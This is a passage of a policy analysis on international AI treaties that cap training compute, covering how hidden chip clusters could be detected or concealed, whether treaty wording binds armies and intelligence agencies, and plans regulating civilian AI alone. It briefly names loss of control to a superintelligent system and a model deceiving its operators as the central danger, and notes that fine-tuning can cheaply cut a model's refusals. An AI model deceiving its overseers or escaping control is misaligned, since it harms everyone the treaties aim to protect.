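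The 2023 compute-cap treaty requires "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to be reported but gives no number for "large". Miotti defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above 10²¹ FLOP. One modern chip can do that much computation in a few weeks, so practically every AI chip qualifies. A government with 5,000 H100s under a military base could decide that they were not a large concentration, even though they could reach the treaty's ban threshold in a week at DeepSeek's rate. The treaty also requires the reporting procedure to allow for the detection of "undeclared or secret facilities", so Miotti evidently had hidden government sites in mind, but nobody can say which of those sites break the rule until the parties agree on a number.

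### Government computers that do no AI work

A rule based on the number of chips covers a lot of government computing that has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues include "every supercomputer" in their examples of covered clusters, and they acknowledge in their commentary that military and intelligence data centres may exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work. El Capitan, a US supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, which puts it at more than 2,700 times the limit. A single B200 server installed on a warship would also be a covered cluster.

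The state must keep covered clusters in declared facilities or move them there. It must also register the location, type and quantity of the chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available. For a signals-intelligence agency, that list may itself be secret. A cluster on a warship raises a different problem, because the ship moves and covered clusters are supposed to stay where inspectors can find them. The agreement allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites but does not exempt them.

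Some government machines might fall outside the definition of an AI chip, which covers both circuits designed mainly for AI and other hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for it. A code-breaking computer would probably not count if its chips could perform only one fixed calculation, but it would count if it used graphics processors, which could also train a model. Another state could not tell which chips the computer used without looking inside.

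A rule that relies on states to declare their own training has the opposite problem of covering too little, because a government that wants a secret military model will not report the run. A government that owns a weather computer with the capacity of 1,000 H100s could use it for five weeks to train a model past the 10²⁴ limit at DeepSeek's rate, then return it to forecasting. An exemption for computers that do no AI work would have applied to this one until the training began.

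The hardware rule also depends on declarations, since each state compiles its own register, but a violation is much easier to prove. If inspectors find 500 H100s in an undeclared building, that is a breach whatever the chips were doing. Under the training rule alone, they would need computer logs or a copy of the model to prove a violation.

For a treaty meant to prevent secret projects, covering too much seems better than covering too little. Broad coverage could still prevent an agreement, because the treaty needs the United States and China, and both have extensive classified computing that they would not want to declare. Raising the limit to 100 H100s would exempt the warship, but an undeclared site of that size could complete a banned training run in about four months.

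### Which clusters can be found

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 is far below that. They consider phasing in the rule by size, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 and another 30 for those above 10,000. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent because it left underground nuclear tests legal, as they were hard to detect. But a phased start gives states more time to hide their smaller clusters.

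Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing it takes an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which looks out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test by Joshua Clymer, a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. That is a single small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively conceals its chips, nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

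Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. That load would be obvious on a home's meter, and it would stand out on a business's own meter because most businesses use much less power at night. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has found illegal cannabis farms of about this size by comparing readings from power lines and meters, and has cut annual electricity theft by more than 80%.

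An evader can also hide a cluster behind the electricity meter of a larger user, such as a factory. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 130 such clusters, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer clusters. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year. By the same method, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only two clusters, would require about 91,000, three times as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out.

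These figures assume that the authorities searching for the cluster can trust the meters. If the government itself is hiding the cluster, other states would have to rely on records that it controls, and a military base with its own generators might not appear in them. Other states can use satellites without the government's permission, but satellites reliably detect only sites with at least about 10,000 H100s. A slightly smaller site could complete a prohibited run in little more than a day at full speed, or in about three and a half days at DeepSeek's rate.

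For clusters between 16 and 10,000 H100s, foreign governments would depend mainly on informants, intercepted communications and sales records. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

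## Whether the wording binds governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies

If an army secretly trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ban threshold in both treaty texts, whether the state had broken the treaty would depend on the operative clauses, the parts that create duties. Miotti's clauses name the military. Scher and colleagues bind the state as a whole and rely on a general rule of international law to cover its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The other plans are vaguer, and the main AI rules that European governments have adopted exclude defence.

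### The operative clauses

Article II of Miotti's treaty requires each state to prohibit "civilian or military development" above the ban threshold, and the separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence has similar wording. A defence ministry therefore could not avoid the ban by hiring civilians to build its model or by arguing that weapons are a separate subject. The treaty does not mention intelligence agencies, but the wording covers both those that belong to the armed forces and civilian ones such as the CIA.

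The verb in Miotti's treaty binds governments less clearly than the adjectives do. A state that "undertakes to prohibit" something promises to make a rule, and a government might claim that the rule applied only to others and that it could still train whatever it liked. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. The court held that the duty to prevent implies a duty not to commit, because it would be paradoxical if a state had to stop other people from doing what its own organs could do freely. That reasoning fits Miotti's treaty well, since hardly anyone except a state carries out "military development". The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the argument by having its parties undertake "to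 prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions.

Below the ban threshold, Miotti's wording covers armed forces less clearly. It requires "any entity" to show appropriate safeguards but does not mention the military, although two other paragraphs of the same article say "civilian or military". A defence ministry's lawyers could argue that this omission exempts the armed forces, but "any entity" is probably broad enough to include them.

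Article VIII has a clearer gap. It requires "civilian artificial intelligence developers" to report evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected breaches of the treaty. Staff at an army laboratory who saw their own model behave dangerously would have no such duty, although the treaty's whistleblower protections would cover them if they spoke up. The state must also report what it knows, but a government that had ordered the project would be unlikely to.

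The articles of the MIRI agreement do not mention training by armed forces. But Article IV includes a promise that Miotti's treaty lacks, "to not conduct" training above the limits. The duty to report training runs above 10²² FLOP applies to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", which suggests that a state's own projects are not exempt.

The commentary also suggests that the agreement covers armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues list classified data among the sensitive material that inspectors may come across when they review a developer's training data. They also justify lighter monitoring at sensitive sites by saying that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all. The lighter rules would be unnecessary if the agreement did not cover those sites.

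### Why an army counts as the state

A state can act only through people, so international law needs a rule about whose acts count as the state's. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the accepted rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and whether it belongs to the central government or a region.

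Under international law, an army's conduct counts as the conduct of its state. Ugandan troops occupied part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998, and in 2005 the International Court of Justice held that their conduct was Uganda's, even where soldiers had disobeyed their instructions.

The rule also covers intelligence agencies. In 1985, agents of the French foreign intelligence service sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour. France at first denied involvement but later admitted responsibility. In 1986 the UN Secretary-General ruled that France owed New Zealand an apology and $7 million.

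Under the MIRI agreement, then, a training run by the US National Security Agency counts as a run by the United States, and one by the People's Liberation Army counts as a run by China. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party, but it still counts as part of the state because Chinese law also makes it part of the country's armed forces. A run would still count as the state's if the responsible minister had never approved it, or if a secrecy law forbade the agency to disclose it. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

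A government that wanted to exempt its armed forces could try to join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some part of the treaty. International law allows this unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles. The MIRI agreement has no clause on the subject, so a state could sign it and declare that Article IV does not apply to its armed forces. The other parties could argue strongly that this defeats the treaty's purpose, because Article I commits each state not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Adding a sentence that forbids reservations would avoid the dispute.

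### Purpose as a defence

A government could also accept that the treaty binds its navy but argue that the purpose of the navy's training exempts it. For example, it might say that the navy used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that recognises submarines from underwater sound, and had no interest in general intelligence. This defence would fail under Article IV of the MIRI agreement, because the training limit depends only on the size of the training run.

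Purpose does matter in two other articles. Article I forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence (ASI). Article XII lets states take protective action against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the hardware. An accusing state would normally have to prove a navy's intent, but Article II removes that burden by presuming that unauthorised development over the limits aims at superintelligence.

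The navy's state would therefore breach Article I as well as Article IV. Its data centre could become a lawful target under Article XII, provided the attack was necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

Article II does not say whether the state may rebut the assumption with evidence. On a literal reading, the state may not, and the navy's only protection is to ask for authorisation before it starts. That is harsh if the model only listens for submarines. But letting states rebut the assumption would lead to long arguments about intentions, with most of the evidence classified and held by the accused state.

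The wording is also unclear about smaller runs. A secret run of 5 × 10²² FLOP breaks the duty to report and obtain approval but is far below the ban threshold. Lawyers could disagree about whether training without approval violates "the limits described in Article IV". If it does, an army that trained a modest translation model without approval would legally be treated as having attempted to build superintelligence.

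The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good precedent for a rule that applies regardless of purpose. It prohibits any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", although both superpowers were interested in using nuclear explosives for excavation when it was negotiated. Observers could not reliably have distinguished an explosion to dig a canal from a weapon test, so the negotiators banned both.

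By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes purpose part of its definition. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Armies may keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, for example, within a national limit of one tonne for the most dangerous chemicals. This works because a chemist can judge whether a stock is too large for testing masks, whereas an inspector cannot tell what a general-purpose model is for from its size.

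### Plans that leave the question open

*New AI safety treaty paper out* says the conditional AI safety treaty "would ideally apply" to models from the private and public sectors, "for civilian or military use". The next sentence is firmer, saying that the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective. A version that both countries joined, but that left out their armed forces, would fall short of the ideal and still meet the only stated condition for effectiveness. The word "ideally" may well be intended as a realistic concession to what governments will sign, but it means negotiators could drop military coverage without abandoning the plan.

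The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* treats states as a possible danger. It describes international institutions that would keep controls on AI from collapsing under "rogue development by state and non-state actors". It does not mention armed forces or intelligence agencies, and a government could argue that a programme it has properly authorised under its own law is not "rogue". The plan's penalties mostly suit companies and would be hard to apply to a state body such as a signals-intelligence agency. National regulators could revoke a developer's licence, prosecute its staff, or dissolve the company and auction its assets.

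*Keep the Future Human* proposes that the US executive branch request the opening pause "for reasons of national security" from companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Because the request is addressed to companies, it would not cover a federal laboratory or a foreign army that owns American chips, though it would cover contractors that train models for either of them.

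The omission of US government laboratories may matter little, because a president can give orders to agencies under his command. The omission is more serious for foreign armies. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would encourage other countries to take "similar steps", and a government that copied the American pause exactly would restrict its companies but not its own laboratories.

### Exclusions in adopted law

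Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act explicitly excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private firm. A contractor that builds a system only for an air force is therefore exempt, but it must comply if it also sells the system to a bank. A ministry that trains a large model for its own use could also argue that it is exempt because the act's duties for such models fall on providers that place them on the EU market.

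The act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The second reason supports dealing with military training in a treaty.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the Framework Convention on AI (2024), a treaty that applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, so an intelligence agency's model is covered only if its government chooses. Those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. National defence, which has been outside the Council's remit since 1949, is excluded entirely, so the convention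 does not cover an army's model. Article 3 also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which would exempt nearly every training run, military or civilian.

These exclusions do limited damage in laws that mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI, but they would defeat a treaty's ban on training above a certain size. If the MIRI agreement contained the EU's clause, a defence ministry could train a superintelligence for exclusively military use without breaking the agreement, and the government claiming the exemption would also hold the evidence of whether it applied.

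### Three test cases

The simplest case is a state training a model on a military base at home. A state can also hire others to train a model, or use computers in another country. The table shows how the two treaty texts would treat a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each case.

| Case | 2023 compute-cap treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry trains the model at its own site | Prohibited | Prohibited |
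| A contractor trains it abroad for the ministry | Arguable for the run itself, but the ministry may not receive or use the model | Prohibited if the host country is a party; otherwise it depends on the contract |
| The ministry trains it on rented chips in a country outside the treaty | Prohibited | Prohibited, but nobody has to declare the chips |

Even at home, a lot of government research takes place outside government bodies. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but a private company, Triad National Security, runs it. Triad is an entity within American jurisdiction, so the government must not permit Los Alamos to train the model, whether or not Triad is an organ of the United States.

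The wording is harder to apply when the ministry hires a company from its own country and the company trains the model in a foreign data centre. If the host country has joined the MIRI agreement, it must stop the run on its territory, whoever ordered it. Otherwise, only the hiring state has any duty. That state may make laws for its companies' conduct abroad, so the company is arguably still "within its jurisdiction". But courts often take jurisdiction to mean mainly territory, and the company could set up a foreign subsidiary, which would normally have the nationality of the country where it was incorporated.

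The run might still count as the ministry's. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text, a private party's conduct is the state's if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contract for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP looks like an instruction, but it is less clear whether a contract counts as one if it specifies only what the finished model must do and leaves the training to the company.

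In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses committed by the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, armed and trained, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. A ministry could try to avoid responsibility for a contractor's training run in the same way, by ordering a product without asking how much compute went into it.

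Scher and colleagues considered work split between countries, but only for research. Article VIII forbids states to support banned research by "funding, procuring, hosting" it or by supplying chips, among other things. Their commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee, in a second country, operates chips in a third. But banned research would mainly concern new methods, such as more efficient training, and a contractor could build a large model with existing methods. If Article IV contained the same list of verbs, it would cover the ministry's contract.

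Miotti's treaty deals with this case better because it also regulates the finished model. A state might dispute whether it had to prohibit a training run in a foreign country, but the treaty also bans transferring, possessing or using the resulting model, so the state's ministry could not lawfully take delivery of it. The MIRI agreement has no equivalent ban, and it requires a party that discovers an oversized run to report it, which gives the ministry another reason not to ask how large the run was.

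In the last case, the ministry's staff train the model from their own country, on chips rented in a country outside the treaty. The promise "to not conduct" such training has no geographical limit, so the MIRI agreement prohibits the run wherever the chips are. Smaller runs abroad may also be illegal, because the inspectors who approve runs above 10²² FLOP must be "physically present at the training facility". If the host country refuses to let them in, the ministry cannot lawfully exceed 10²² FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the ban threshold.

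However, the rule on facilities does not cover a data centre that the ministry uses abroad. Article V applies to chip clusters within a party's jurisdiction, and this data centre is in a country outside the agreement, so neither government has to declare it. The agreement's presumption against selling AI chips to such countries is meant to keep these data centres small, but those countries would keep the chips they already had. Scher and colleagues discuss the reverse arrangement, in which a country outside the agreement rents chips inside it. This is less of a problem, because the chips are in a monitored facility whoever the customer is.

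The Chemical Weapons Convention uses broader wording. Its parties must destroy chemical weapons in any place under their "jurisdiction or control" and must not permit banned activities in any place under their control. Scher and colleagues quote the phrase from the convention's rule on challenge inspections, which one state can request at a suspected site in another, but their own rules on training and chips refer only to jurisdiction.

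The word "control" would matter most at military bases on foreign soil. If an army kept 500 H100s at a base in a country that had not joined the agreement, the army's government could say that the base was on foreign territory and outside its jurisdiction, even though its own soldiers controlled access. Under the convention's wording, it would still have to declare those chips, as well as any in territory that the army occupied.

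The phrase would help less with rented chips, because the convention's formula applies to places, and a customer controls the computation it pays for but not the building. An AI treaty could instead require each state to declare every large cluster that it owns, operates or rents, wherever the cluster is.

The convention also requires states to extend their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world, which would help with contractors. The rule applies to people, not companies, but a company needs engineers to train a model, and any who are nationals of the hiring state could be prosecuted when they return home. However, a government might not prosecute engineers for work that its own defence ministry had ordered.

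## The case for and against covering military training

Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement both apply to armed forces, which makes them harder to sign. Some researchers would regulate companies now and leave armies out, at least to begin with. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out the fullest such plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call regulating military AI "an urgent problem" and want governments to work on it in parallel. The two sides disagree mostly about what is feasible and what should come first, but the order may determine whether a treaty that bans training works at all.

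### The danger from a military model

The treaty drafters mainly fear that a developer will lose control of a system more capable than its makers. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, an army can't do it any more than a company can. In the ICT4Peace paper *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) argues that safety rules should follow "what systems can do, not who built them". He is referring to American, Chinese and European models, and expects rivals to find identical obligations easier to negotiate, but the same reasoning applies to a company and a ministry in one country.

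Militaries could well be more reckless developers than companies. Trager and colleagues point out that armed forces can compete much more severely than firms do, and that states behind the technological frontier may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They recall that the first nuclear test went ahead even though Manhattan Project scientists saw a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere.

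A defence ministry might reply that it guards its secrets better than any company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, partly agrees. He ranks three ways of building advanced AI: a private project, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The national project comes first for security (protection against theft) and second for safety, ahead of the private one. It comes last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse, because other states may fear that its owner will use the system against them. These rankings are one author's judgement, but the distinction between security and safety is useful, because guards and isolated networks keep thieves out but do much less about a model that deceives the people who run it.

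### Relabelling

A treaty that excludes military training must also distinguish it from civilian training, which is hard to do for general-purpose models. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) expect the technology to have substantial civilian and military uses.

Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes" such as military or intelligence work. In their introduction, however, they say the distinction depends on where the technology is applied. If a company trains a chatbot on its own initiative and later sells it to an air force, the chatbot is civilian under the definition because no state directed the work. It would become military under the introduction's test when the air force starts using it.

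The definition seems the better choice for a rule about training because an inspector can apply it before anyone knows who the customers will be. But a government could exploit it by putting a military officer in charge of a company's project and declaring its purpose sensitive, without changing the engineers, chips or model.

If a treaty exempts military training, stricter civilian rules give companies more reason to label their projects as military. A company that only has to file a risk assessment would be unlikely to transfer its project to the army to avoid filing one. Under a flat ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a military label would be the only way to keep training large models. Miotti, like Scher and colleagues, wants a ban and therefore needs the treaty to cover military training much more than researchers who want licences do.

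After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The convention banned biological weapons for everyone, but it had no inspectors to check what Biopreparat was doing. An AI treaty that covers military training can fail in the same way if it has no inspectors to check compliance.

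Data centres are becoming as hard to classify as civilian or military as AI models are. According to Stauffacher, attackers struck large commercial data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that their computing capacity supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. He warns that compute thresholds, like most current approaches, assume that AI infrastructure stays civilian and identifiable. An agency with authority over only civilian computing would have to decide whether it still covered data centres like these.

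### What rivals believe about each other

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it may be too pessimistic to describe the race to advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as many people do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore has good reason to do the same, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

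Assigning values to the outcomes in the example shows roughly how much trust this takes. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, and a shared world at 75. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the country's expected value in each case.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
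| Country races | 50 | 35 |

With these numbers, the country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will too. A more hostile country that valued a world led by its rival at 20 and a shared world at 60 would need to be 84% sure that its rival would hold back.

An agreement that covers only companies cannot by itself assure the United States or China that the other has stopped large training runs. Even if inspectors confirmed that every Chinese company had stopped, American officials would still have to guess what the People's Liberation Army was doing, and Chinese officials would have to guess about the Pentagon. Belfield adds that a purely national project could hide the start of a large training run more easily than a joint one, whose members would have to tell each other when the run began and how much compute it used.

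Covering military training would not help with every government, though. Carlsmith notes that some may not believe in the risk, and such a government would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

### The plan to regulate civilian AI alone

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards and certify whole countries rather than individual companies. To be certified, a country might have to license the development of models above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators of those data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

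Certified countries would enforce the plan through trade, by refusing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Each country's own regulator would normally inspect its companies, so a country with leading companies would not have to show their secrets to foreign officials. In slides presenting the plan, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) lists not needing a treaty as one of its advantages.

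One argument for leaving out military training is that industry leads AI development. Trager and colleagues report that in 2022 industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. They also argue that civilian regulation is feasible now because the leading AI states are already discussing domestic rules, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect military and intelligence systems to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

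Civil aviation, the main model for proposals that exclude military training, has the same exclusion. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, does not apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service. The organisation has still made airliners safer, because good maintenance rules protect airline passengers whether or not the air force follows them. But if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control, everyone on Earth is at risk, and one unregulated military project can cancel the benefit of all the civilian rules.

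Trager and colleagues expect their plan to have some indirect effect on armies, because military technology usually depends on civilian technology and supply chains, and because civilian safety rules could become the standard for judging military systems. The organisation could also keep a register of AI chips, which would give an indication of how many chips armies might have even if it listed only civilian owners. If manufacturers had sold ten million chips and the register contained nine million, at most one million could be in military hands, on the black market or out of use.

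### Whether states would accept military coverage

States dislike showing their security programmes to foreigners, so a treaty that requires it may get no signatures. A treaty covering only civilian training would at least restrain companies.

Some precedents suggest the obstacle can be overcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military stocks and laboratories, provides for inspections, and has 193 parties, which had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. New START allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. However, both agreements concern weapons that inspectors can recognise and count. Neither gave inspectors a general right to observe the design of new weapons, which is closer to what overseeing a military training run would involve.

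The Chemical Weapons Convention also took a long time. Formal work on it began in Geneva in 1980, states agreed on the text in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, a treaty that covers military AI training could arrive too late even if every government eventually signed it.

Exempting military training removes only part of the opposition to inspections, because companies resist them too. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

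The civilian route has also been slow. In 2023, Trager and colleagues recommended that governments agree on the structure of the new regime within six months of a global summit. Three years later, no state has set up the organisation. Civilian rules may still be easier to agree on than arms control, as they predicted, but arms control agreements are themselves hard to reach.

### Whether a civilian agency would grow to cover armies

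Belfield describes in more detail how an agency could grow from existing institutions. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share data and methods through their international network. Governments would turn the results into common standards at AI summits. An International AI Agency would then monitor compliance, at first by checking published documents and later by monitoring chips remotely. Finally, it would try out inspections of the largest data centres. A second agreement would reserve the most advanced chips for countries that met the agency's standards.

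Belfield compares this to the IAEA, whose early safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA did not agree its model for extensive inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. Belfield expects the first version of his proposed agency to consist of American allies, without China. He proposes no separate rule for military training, but suggests rival powers might eventually need "a new START for AI", with the intensive mutual monitoring that the nuclear treaties used.

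The IAEA's history only partly supports the hope that civilian oversight will spread to armies. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have never had to place their weapons programmes under the agency's safeguards. The superpowers limited their arsenals through separate negotiations, and at first checked compliance with satellites and other intelligence. The agency's civilian experience did prove useful once a state had decided to disarm. In 1993, 36 years after the agency was founded, South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors then verified the dismantlement.

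The precedent of civil aviation is even less encouraging, since the exclusion for military aircraft is still in force after 80 years. Governments that start with civilian AI should probably expect to negotiate military limits separately, as Trager and colleagues recommend, rather than wait for the civilian agency to add them to its mandate.

### How much training governments do

The case for a civilian-only agreement is stronger if armies buy their models than if they train them, and recent evidence from the United States is mostly about buying. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national security missions, under contracts worth up to $200 million each. At the price DeepSeek paid for computing, $200 million would cover 125 training runs of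 10²⁴ FLOP, so a lack of money is not what keeps the Pentagon from training its own models.

The Pentagon can give its workers AI tools without training any models itself. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. In September the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which had previously offered Google's Gemini, and opened them to three million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

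Two other reports from that month relate more closely to training. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. The phrase could mean further training on military data, or only instructions given to the model before each conversation. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request became public through a lawsuit over public records.

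A developer can make a model refuse fewer requests by training it further on examples of the desired answers, which takes very little compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens uses about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 0.5% of the lowest threshold in any of the drafts. Nearly all the computation behind a military model made this way happens earlier, when a company trains the original model. A civilian-only regime would cover that first stage because the company is not working under the state's direct authority. For now, it would therefore cover most of the training behind the Pentagon's chatbots, but not the changes that adapt them for military use.

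Public bodies elsewhere have trained large models from scratch. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Two Swiss federal universities developed Apertus, which Stauffacher recommends as an example for other countries. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both exceed the ban threshold in the two treaty texts. Neither is a military project, but they show that a state can train at this scale without a leading AI company.

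The boundary is less clear at the US Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which required the department to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal data. A materials model from that platform might help with both batteries and warheads. Under Trager and colleagues' definition, the state would clearly have authority over the project, but the government's lawyers would have to decide whether its purpose was sensitive.

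No public evidence shows that any army has trained a general-purpose model above 10²⁴ FLOP from scratch, but this is weak evidence that none has, because few outsiders would notice a classified training run of that size. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of civilian rules, leaves out defence for a similar reason. Governments often regulate defence through unpublished documents, so a researcher who finds no rules cannot tell whether any exist.

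Governments' public commitments on military AI mostly concern how armies use it. The American Political Declaration of 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for testing and responsible human command but sets no limit on training. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country's army could train a superintelligence without breaking either commitment.

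### When leaving armies out would defeat the agreement

Governments could train more AI models themselves if leading models come to cost more than companies can pay. In 2024, Belfield expected that, on existing trends, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the biggest companies might be able to afford that, but that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably require a state.

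He considers outright nationalisation unlikely and favours the partnership with allies and companies, organised somewhat like the F-35 fighter programme. The US government would probably make the main decisions, and its security agencies would guard the site. A civilian-only regime might not cover such a project, even one training the world's most powerful model. Belfield suggests that his international agency could oversee the project. The agency would then be involved in state-led development before anyone had decided how to treat militaries.

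A disagreement with a supplier could also push a ministry towards training its own models. It might do so if companies will not provide models that behave as it wants, or if it has to move its classified work from one company to another within weeks.

The importance of covering military training depends on what the agreement is for. A licensing regime that covers nine-tenths of large training runs probably prevents about nine-tenths of the accidents it targets, so it is still worth having if an army trains outside it. A ban on superintelligence, however, fails if even one project builds it. The compute threshold also matters, because almost any army could afford a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, but few could afford one above 10²⁷.

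A ban on only civilian training would also make state training more likely. Companies would have idle chips and thousands of engineers who could no longer work on large training runs, and the exempt defence ministry would be the only employer still allowed to use them for that work. Governments could try to guard against this with a clause that extended the agreement to armies as soon as any state trained above the limit. But the clause would take effect only if someone detected the first military run, and the signatories would have exempted armies to avoid the inspections needed to detect it.

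## Licences, approvals and projects allowed above the limit

A developer needs permission to train a model that falls between the oversight threshold and the ban threshold. ControlAI would leave the decision to national regulators, while Scher and colleagues would give it to American and Chinese inspectors. Some drafts also let a joint international laboratory, or the developers of certain applications, exceed the ban threshold. Most of these rules suit companies better than governments, because a government might have to ask itself for permission.

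### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI has condensed the licensing part of *A Narrow Path* into briefs for national governments. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

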